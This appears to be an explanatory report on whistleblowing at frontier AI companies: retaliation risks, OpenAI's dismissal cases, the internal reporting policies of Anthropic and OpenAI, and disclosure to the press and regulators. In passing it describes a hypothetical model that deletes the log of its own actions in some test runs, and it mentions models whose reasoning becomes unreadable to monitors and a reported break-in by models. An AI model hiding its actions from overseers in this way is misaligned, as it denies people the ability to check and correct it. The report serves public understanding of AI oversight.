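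Most of this tenfold drop comes from making retaliation rarer. If the law only compensated people afterwards, and the chance of retaliation stayed at 50%, the cost would be $500,000, compared with $200,000 if it only deterred employers and nobody recovered anything. With other numbers, compensation could matter more. It also helps deter retaliation, because an employer that expects to pay compensation has a reason not to retaliate.

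The formula treats a 50% chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million, but few people would if the money were 85% of their wealth. Economists often assume instead that each doubling of wealth matters equally to a person. On that assumption, someone in Kokotajlo's position would view the unprotected gamble as equivalent to a certain loss of about $1.44 million, and the protected gamble as equivalent to a certain loss of about $127,000. Paying staff in shares makes this worse because it ties much of their savings to the employer they might have to criticise.

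Even employees who win their cases often recover disappointingly little. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and won both legal cases he brought. AIWI says he received about £10,000 and is still unemployed. Of the six named whistleblowers whose stories AIWI tells, three founded organisations that work on AI accountability and one still works for the company whose product they criticised. These outcomes may be better than usual, because AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, and people with new roles are easier to find and write about.

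Some costs are hard to express in dollars.

- **Career.** A researcher whom one frontier developer has dismissed for leaking may find that the few others are wary too.
- **Immigration status.** Many AI researchers in the United States are there on visas tied to their jobs. Someone on an H-1B visa, the commonest kind for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.
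- **Loyalty.** Staff may believe in the company's mission, and their colleagues are often their friends. A disclosure can hurt people who had nothing to do with the problem.
- **Influence.** A safety researcher who has lost their job can no longer object to the next risky launch, and that is a cost to everyone else as well as to the researcher.

Besides fear, an employee may keep quiet about a problem because they sincerely expect to do more good by staying at the company and keeping their influence there. But the same reasoning would equally justify silence about the next problem, and staying silent also protects the employee's shares.

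The formula also leaves out the chance that speaking makes AI development safer, which an employee would weigh against what they stand to lose. But the employee bears nearly all of the loss, and almost all of the benefit goes to other people. Someone could therefore think that a disclosure was well worth making for society and still reasonably decide that they had too much to lose to make it themselves.

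Anonymity should lower the chance of retaliation, but companies have become better at identifying anonymous sources. According to AIWI, anonymous insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news articles containing leaked information with those records and work out which employees had seen the information. A company has good reason to look for someone who sells its training methods, but employees know that the same tool would also find someone who had leaked a safety test.

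### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

Employees judge the risk of retaliation partly by what has happened to colleagues. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. It was not clear at the time what they had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

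Aschenbrenner gave his version two months later in a podcast interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz goes through in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing it. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

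The leak was a brainstorming document on safety that Aschenbrenner had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He called the document benign, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, and said he had first removed anything sensitive. He said the confidential material OpenAI pointed to was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

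OpenAI said the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his dismissal. It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Unlike most cases of this kind, this one involves an identifiable act, because Aschenbrenner agrees that he shared a document. He and OpenAI disagree about whether it was confidential and why the company reacted as it did. If his account is right, the document gave OpenAI a ground for action and the memo made the penalty harsher, so the breach and the retaliation were both partly real.

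### The safety executive, January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Demand Progress, a campaign group, said she had also warned about OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation.

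The evidence that the dismissal was retaliation is weak because it rests only on the dismissal coming after her objections. Executives often object to product plans, and someone who has objected can also mistreat a colleague. Outsiders have no record of the complaint, the investigation or her answer to it. The stated reason also does not concern secrecy, so even a full account of what she knew about ChatGPT would not show whether the accusation was true.

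### Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026

The best-documented case began as a dispute about whether people would still be able to read a model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps is one of the best ways to catch a model that misbehaves. Some new designs would let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where no one could read it.

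The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to it in an internal channel. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised them to talk.

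Meanwhile, Balesni's colleague Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack workspace and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff called in people including Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones they found Signal chats with Greenblatt set to delete messages automatically. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

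The researchers say in their posts and interviews that they heard different reasons. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and the Hindustan Times article report most of these reasons.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were at fault |
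| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked for the access to be removed, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

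OpenAI rejects the dismissed researchers' account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement of 9 October, in which research leaders said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. The company told the American broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that there was more than one violation and that the problem extended beyond the work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

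OpenAI had grounds to be nervous about leaks. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and a few weeks before the dismissals became news, police had arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms. If an employee discusses model designs on a private phone using disappearing messages, the company can't check what was said. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Even if that is true, a company could reasonably forbid them for work on its secrets.

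The researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees on 8 October. Mowshowitz reproduces its three requests, which were that OpenAI should:

1. keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw
2. preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models
3. go on supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere

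OpenAI said it strongly agreed with all of them. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it was sincere, so outsiders can learn little from the reply.

OpenAI has not identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, the policies it says they broke, or the further breach it says their letter left out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct without giving specifics. The allegation against Wang is especially unclear because OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with her access to the inbox itself. Nobody has said publicly who spoke to The Information.

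On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but no reply seems to have become public.

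### Retaliation or a real breach

Outsiders have followed the October case closely but still cannot say who is right, mainly because most of the visible evidence would look the same either way. The company would cite its confidentiality policy and decline to give details whether it had caught a serious leak or wanted to be rid of its critics. The dismissed employees would probably deny wrongdoing in both cases, sometimes sincerely, because people often disagree about what a policy covers.

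The timing of the dismissals doesn't settle the question either. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, notes that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord on working with outside evaluators two days before the dismissals. Koch, Turner and Scorah, who help AI whistleblowers, treat the sequence as damning. But the dismissals also came a month after the article about Astra, and a leak inquiry might take about that long.

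An honest inquiry could have ended with the same names, even though it also looks suspicious that all three employees were known for pressing safety concerns. OpenAI was looking for people who talked to an outside safety researcher, and the staff who do that are mostly the ones who care most about safety.

Korbak had posted publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had posted, as an OpenAI employee, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. If OpenAI dismissed people for criticism alone, it could have dismissed them then, so these posts are slight evidence in its favour. They do not rule out Korbak's own theory, however. He thinks the company dismissed him for months of warnings that it was losing the ability to monitor its models, and those warnings related to its newest product.

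The truth may also be less dramatic than either account. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of Balesni hopes the cause was only a badly run investigation by people who were paranoid and short of sleep after a difficult summer. A company might also have mixed motives, punishing a genuine but minor violation severely because the person has been a nuisance.

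OpenAI holds nearly all of the better evidence. The most useful evidence would show how it treated other employees who did the same things. The security team interviewed more people than it dismissed. If some of those who kept their jobs had also used disappearing messages with outsiders, the stated reason for dismissal would look weaker. Written reasons from the time would also help, but Korbak says he received none.

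OpenAI has legitimate reasons to withhold this evidence. Publishing accusations against named people invites lawsuits and invades their privacy, and describing a leaked secret could spread it further. Mowshowitz acknowledges this, but adds that being specific did not help the company in 2024. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and the explanation made the company look worse. Courts can examine such evidence without publishing all of it, and whistleblower laws set out what each side must prove, but a case that never reaches court may never be resolved.

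### Unclear rules on talking to evaluators

Colleagues who stayed at OpenAI don't know who was right. If they believe the researchers, they will conclude that working closely with an outside evaluator can end a career, and if they believe the company, they know that the three crossed a line but not where it was. Employees who can't tell which conversations break the rules can reduce the risk only by having fewer of them. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

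Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is an interested witness, and OpenAI says many of its researchers already work with such groups productively. Any such effect would be hard to measure, because an evaluator can count the interviews it holds but not the employees who considered getting in touch and decided against it.

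Clearer rules would reduce the guesswork, but they might still prevent the most important conversations. In October 2026 Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architecture, the internal design of its models. Employees who follow that rule know what they can safely say, but whether a new model hides its reasoning is a question about architecture, so an employee with Balesni's worry might not be able to explain it fully to METR.

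OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four outside organisations. The terms for one of them, Apollo Research, let OpenAI choose which staff Apollo's assessors may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If any other employee approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

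A rule like this protects trade secrets and makes clear to staff what is allowed. It is much less useful to someone with a concern about management, because management would learn who had raised it. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may still report the refusal. Korbak, Balesni and Wang all criticised the terms for making it easy for the company to hide information.

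A month earlier, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An employee could then describe a problem to an evaluator without having to trust that their manager would take it well.

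## How AI companies handle concerns raised inside

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules for staff reporting safety concerns internally. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures for 2021, in which about 75% of successful whistleblowers had raised the matter with their employer before going to the agency.

The engineer in the earlier example, whose model deleted the log of its actions in 4 of 200 test runs, could report this at either company, but the two would handle the report quite differently.

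### Reporting a concern at Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's safety framework. Anthropic gave staff the current version in February 2026 and, according to its change log, posted it publicly on 24 March. A separate internal policy, which Anthropic has not published, covers breaches of the law and of other company rules.

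The engineer would therefore have to work out whether anyone had breached the RSP. A model deleting logs, though worrying, is less likely to be the breach than something a person did, such as skipping a required test or leaving the result out of a risk report. An engineer who isn't sure can ask informally, an option Anthropic added in February. This probably helps, since few engineers will know the framework well enough to be certain.

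The engineer can make a formal report through an anonymous hotline on a platform from NAVEX, an outside company. The platform gives the engineer a password for logging back in, so the investigator can ask follow-up questions without learning the engineer's identity.

The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the RSP. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held that post when AIWI looked at the first published version in December 2025. A report about the officer goes to another leader, who in the December version was the company's president. The officer knows the rules well and has the standing to demand records. But a breach of the RSP is partly the officer's own failure, so the officer may be judging their own work even when the report doesn't name them.

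The board receives quarterly reports, so knowledge of a breach should not stay with one executive for long. Anthropic "may" also tell the public, which leaves that choice to the company.

Anthropic has other channels for concerns that don't involve a breach. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. The engineer could raise the four runs in the forum without accusing anyone, but might have to give their name, because the anonymous safety channel is for potential breaches of the RSP.

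### Reporting a concern at OpenAI

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. The policy grew from three pages to 13 in a January 2026 revision, which separates misconduct from what OpenAI calls AI Safety Concerns (OpenAI, 2026). A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, so an employee would not need to identify a broken rule to raise one.

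OpenAI has a fairly complete process for handling reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy, then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. After some kinds of complaint, it may follow up 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation.

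OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings first, but they can go to the Compliance team at any time. They can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. Compliance consults people who know the subject and then considers whether the right decision-makers have enough information. If they do, Compliance can close the matter, even if the employee who raised it still thinks the decision is dangerous. If they don't, Compliance can take the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that reviews risks) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

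OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and the deadlines for misconduct do not apply to it. An engineer who reports a colleague's fraud should therefore hear back within two days, while one who reports that a model deletes its logs has no guaranteed response date. A disagreement about a launch is not misconduct, and a compliance officer can't settle whether behavior seen in 4 of 200 runs matters. These are reasonable arguments for a different kind of review, but they don't explain why it has no deadline.

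The engineer might get the stronger process by describing the same events differently. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as a safety concern, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If a manager had knowingly skipped a required test, the engineer could report misconduct and the deadlines would apply.

The new policy is still a clear improvement for someone in this position. OpenAI's earlier version (2024) classed launches and research plans as business or policy decisions and sent complaints about them to the team in charge, so the engineer's warning could have gone straight back to the people preparing the launch. The company also gave feedback only case by case. Transformer criticised the old channels for running through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute. Compliance now manages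 the Integrity Line, although AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds its independence from lawyers, HR and executives unclear.

Some of the changes are less favourable to staff. In 2024 OpenAI forbade its personnel to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. The main text of the 2026 version has no such ban, and OpenAI instead assures staff that it cannot access metadata that would identify them. A technical barrier may well be stronger than a rule, but it does little to protect someone who reports a concern about a test that only three people ran, because the content of the report could reveal who wrote it.

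The 2026 policy also counts leaks to the media and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct that staff should report. Unapproved channels later came up in the October dismissals. OpenAI does let staff approach outside authorities without telling the company.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, January 2026 | OpenAI, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Suspected breaches of the RSP | Misconduct, and any good-faith AI safety concern | Misconduct, and disagreements with company decisions |
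| Who may report | Staff and board members, and apparently research partners | Employees, interns, agents and others who provide services | Officers, employees and extended workers |
| Who investigates | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another leader | Compliance, HR or security teams for misconduct; Compliance and subject experts review safety concerns | Unnamed "dedicated functions" for misconduct; the responsible team for other concerns |
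| Anonymity | Outside hotline with two-way messages | Integrity Line with two-way messages | Integrity Line, and a ban on seeking out reporters |
| Conflicts of interest | Another leader handles reports about the officer | A check before OpenAI assigns a misconduct case | No provision |
| Deadlines | None for replying to the reporter | 2 business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety | None |
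| Route to the board | Quarterly reports | OpenAI may notify the relevant board committee | Certain misconduct cases go to the Audit Committee |
| External reporting | Staff may go to authorities | Staff may go to authorities; in the EU, sometimes to the media | Staff may go to government agencies |
| Published statistics | None | None | None |

### What other developers have published

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered nine companies from the United States, China and Europe, and found public whistleblowing policies only at Anthropic and OpenAI. The other large American developers had not published a full policy by July 2026.

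In late 2025, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public whistleblowing policy, and pointed to Google's code of conduct. The code lists people staff can approach and forbids retaliation, but the internal policies behind it remain private. Google DeepMind also said it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to the board or a regulator if it misses these deadlines. Those terms would be better than either published policy offers, but outsiders can't check them because the text isn't public. In 2026 the company reported no changes.

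Meta publishes its harassment policy and a summary of its whistleblower policy, but shares the full whistleblower policy only with its personnel. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure, with an anonymous option, for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. Reports would go to its governance staff, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk.

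xAI has published no policy. In the 2025 survey it described one that covered only violations of law and protected external reports only when they went to a competent regulator. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

Microsoft, which is not among the nine companies, publishes annual whistleblowing statistics, as do Volkswagen and Siemens, according to the Institute. These statistics cover a whole company, so readers can probably learn little from them about how it treats a warning about an AI model.

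AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their policies, with more than 35 signatories. AIWI's *AI Companies* grades openness on three levels:

- **Level 0:** the company discloses that a policy exists and gives contact details.
- **Level 1:** outsiders can read the policy.
- **Level 2:** the company also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation.

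OpenAI was the only company at Level 1 when the campaign began, and Anthropic joined it in December 2025. No company has reached Level 2. The levels do not measure quality, so a company could reach Level 1 by publishing a terrible policy, or Level 2 by publishing figures that show most people who raised concerns were unhappy.

AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies because the policies contain no trade secrets. The two published policies, which cover procedures, not models, support this. AIWI also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. According to The Information, some AI companies' first reaction to the campaign was not entirely friendly.

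### How good the policies are

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy in detail, comparing it with Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The reviewers included an employment lawyer and Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the group that drafted the international standard on whistleblowing systems. AIWI then sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. After a preliminary reading of the 2026 version, AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

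AIWI still found no way to appeal an outcome and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. California's SB 53 requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates to the person who reported, but AIWI found no promise of them in OpenAI's text.

The Future of Life Institute instead scores policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups, then averages the group scores. It gives an item 0 when it has no information on it. The earlier scores come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

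| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means very little. In July the Institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, down from 10 in November, although OpenAI's policy clearly provides it. A 10 would raise OpenAI's average to 5.6. Google DeepMind scored 10 on all four items about AI safety, but the printed average for that group is 9. Correcting that average to 10 would raise Google DeepMind's overall score to 5.8 and put it first.

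A larger problem is that the Institute gives credit for survey answers as well as published text, and it acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. Google DeepMind scored 10 for protecting staff who go to the media as a last resort, based on a policy that outsiders can't read. The company had also told the Institute that its confidentiality clauses limit public disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with a full score. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose texts anyone can check, scored 5 and 0 on the same item. Similarly, Meta's score for AI safety provisions rose from 0 to 8 while the company was still developing its procedure for catastrophic risks.

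The scores are more informative about what nearly every company lacks. All nine scored 0 for measuring whether their system works, for outside certification and for watching for retaliation in the year after a case closes. AIWI also found no sign that OpenAI monitors its system. The two assessments aren't independent, because AIWI supported the Institute's research on policy quality and used the Institute's data in its own review. Anthropic says it will check compliance with its policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews, but it has not published any results.

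### Whether the channels work

A company with a good policy can still have a bad record. Meta's score more than doubled between November 2025 and July 2026, while the company was still enforcing its non-disparagement agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams. The Institute asks a panel of experts to grade each company's governance on its conduct as well as its written policies. The panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies.

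Anthropic had no publicly reported case of retaliation when the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company where staff were too frightened to complain might also have no reported cases. The grades also don't cover OpenAI's dismissals in October, after the cut-off.

The most direct evidence on staff trust comes from AIWI, which interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. AIWI reports that a large share of them did not know about or did not understand their company's internal system for raising concerns. In an anonymous survey, one insider said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when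 someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If so, employees could attract attention just by learning how to report a concern.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, how it found them or how the answers differed between companies. Its findings also seem to predate Anthropic publishing its policy and OpenAI revising its own. People who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so the interviews may overstate distrust. They could also understate how many employees don't know the whistleblowing procedure, because people who talk to AIWI have presumably thought about whistleblowing more than most of their colleagues have.

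Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty about how they handle internal concerns by surveying their staff. The Institute's standard for good practice includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

### The case for reporting internally

An internal report is usually the quickest way to fix a problem. An engineer who finds a worrying test result before a launch can show colleagues the logs the same afternoon, and they may see at once that the test was faulty. If it wasn't, the engineer can take the result to the people in the company who can delay the launch. An outside agency would first have to learn what the test measures and how the model normally behaves. The engineer also doesn't have to work out which details are trade secrets, because nothing leaves the company.

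Research on other industries gives this some support. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may have let firms correct problems early, but it may also be that well-run firms both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

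These processes are weak because the company judges itself. OpenAI's Compliance staff may have to tell the senior leaders they work for that a launch decision was badly informed. Reviews can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. If everyone at a company assumes that a rival will release a similar model within weeks, the reviewer is likely to assume it too, and to find the launch more reasonable than an outsider would. An appeal to someone independent would help, but the Institute gave both Anthropic and OpenAI 0 for appeals.

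Reporting internally can also be risky. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented involved people who had reported internally first. That share is high partly because most whistleblowers report internally first anyway. If 75% of all whistleblowers did so, as was true of the SEC's successful whistleblowers in 2021, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as others. If 90% did, the ratio would be about two. Neither ratio is reliable, because the figures describe different groups, but some extra risk is plausible, since an employer can only retaliate against people it knows have reported.

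AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises people generally to avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports. This may be sound advice for the individual, but if everyone followed it, companies would hear about dangerous models later than they do now.

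### Whether a report has ever changed a decision

There seems to be no public case of a formal internal report making a frontier developer delay, change or cancel a model. The nearest examples concern personal misconduct. A senior sales employee at Google in London reported a manager for sexual talk in front of clients, and Google later dismissed him for gross misconduct. She said Google then retaliated against her, but an employment tribunal rejected all her claims. At the Chinese company Alibaba in 2021, an employee's internal complaints of sexual assault had no result until she made them public. Alibaba then dismissed the manager she had accused, and a few months later dismissed her as well.

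The lack of known cases in which a safety report worked is only weak evidence that the channels fail. When a report works, the company can fix the problem and delay a launch without saying why, whereas a failed report is more likely to reach the press. Many warnings probably also change decisions in ordinary meetings, without anyone filing a report. However, a company could publish a success without naming anyone, and doing so would improve its reputation.

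Anthropic informally shared some information on how staff use its reporting channel as part of METR's review of the RSP. AIWI would like the company to publish such figures regularly, which would make it the first AI company at Level 2. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, since a low number could mean that little goes wrong or that nobody trusts the channel. It would be more useful to know how many reports led to a change and how many of the people who made reports still worked there a year later.

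## Anonymous disclosures to journalists and reports to authorities

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They said the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly, and that nothing changed. The public did not learn of the exchange until late September, when The New York Times reported it. If a company does not act on an internal warning, the employee who raised it can take it to a journalist, who can publish it, or to an authority such as a regulator, which may be able to investigate.

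### How a confidential disclosure works

The sources that newspapers call anonymous are usually anonymous only to readers. The reporter knows who they are and has promised not to tell.

The engineer whose model deleted the log of its actions in 4 of 200 test runs could describe this to a reporter or hand over the test record. The record is far more convincing but also riskier for the engineer, because perhaps only a few people could open it.

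The reporter has to find out whether the engineer works at the company, whether the record is genuine and whether it means what the engineer thinks. A second source helps only if they know about the runs independently. Few reporters can judge a safety test alone, so they may ask an outside researcher to read the record. Before publishing, reporters normally put the claims to the company. The company can then correct a mistake or explain that the test was faulty, but it can also start looking for the source.

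A careful reader can often tell how much of an anonymous account the reporters verified. In the Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) write that they saw the messages in which the two employees raised their worries, but they cite only the employees for the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. According to a note with the article, the paper grants a source anonymity only if the information is newsworthy and credible and gives readers real insight. Readers have to trust the editors on this because they can't question the source.

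### How a company can trace the source

A company can check who opened a file, who knew the details in an article and who has been in touch with outsiders. During the inquiry before OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals, security staff asked to see employees' Signal chats with one outside researcher.

OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks, which would speed up leak investigations. It lists the files and channels that contain the information in a news article, and the people who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarises The Information's original report. The claim rests on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The claim is plausible, though, because OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that could do this.

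Combining access records can greatly narrow the list of people who might have leaked information. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and an article contains three internal details, each of which a random 10% of staff could see. About 400 people could have leaked any one detail, but only about 4,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4 could have seen all three. In practice the list would be longer, because colleagues on one team tend to see the same files.

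The method can also point to the wrong people. If three employees each gave the reporter one detail, perhaps none of them had access to all three details. Someone who had access to everything may never have spoken to a reporter. Reporters can protect a source by leaving details out, but then readers get a vaguer story that is harder to check.

### What a journalist and an authority can do

| | Journalist | Authority |
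|---|---|---|
| Getting records | Depends on what sources and the company hand over | Can often order a company to produce them |
| Informing the public | Can publish as soon as the checks are done | May say nothing for years, or ever |
| Choice of subject | Anything newsworthy | Only matters within its legal powers |
| Forcing a change | Has only publicity | May be able to fine, sue or issue orders |

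The limits on an authority's powers matter a lot for AI. The US Federal Trade Commission protects consumers, so it could investigate a company that advertises a harmful product as safe, but it would have less obvious grounds to act on an unreleased model that deletes its logs. The European Union's AI rules are broader, and since November 2025 insiders have been able to use a secure tool to report concerns under those rules.

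Authorities can also open an investigation without saying what prompted it. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Whether any employee's report contributed to the investigation is not public.

Journalists and officials can make each other more effective. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI answered a letter from Representative Greg Casar about its security incidents. According to Constantin, Casar and 19 colleagues complained in October that the reply had left out the two employees' warnings, which they knew about from the Times. Omitting the warnings is not the same as lying, and how much the omission matters depends on what Casar had asked. But without the article, the lawmakers would probably not have known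 that anything was missing.

Both routes depend on someone who knows about a problem being willing to disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from the company's internal messaging system. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) recounts that executives told staff and the board that April. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer data, and they did not tell law enforcement because they did not think a foreign government was involved. Unnamed sources told the Times about the hack in the summer of 2024.

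### Frances Haugen at Facebook

Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021 became a model for later ones because she took the same documents to the press, a regulator and legislators. Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal material before she left. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles in September without naming her. Her lawyers sent complaints to the SEC, arguing that Facebook had misled investors. In October she revealed her name in a television interview, and two days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee.

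The best-known documents concerned Instagram, which Facebook owns. Facebook's researchers wrote on one internal slide that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that most of them said Instagram made no difference or helped. This was a reasonable correction, and outsiders could judge it because the research was now public. Facebook also could not deny that it had studied the question.

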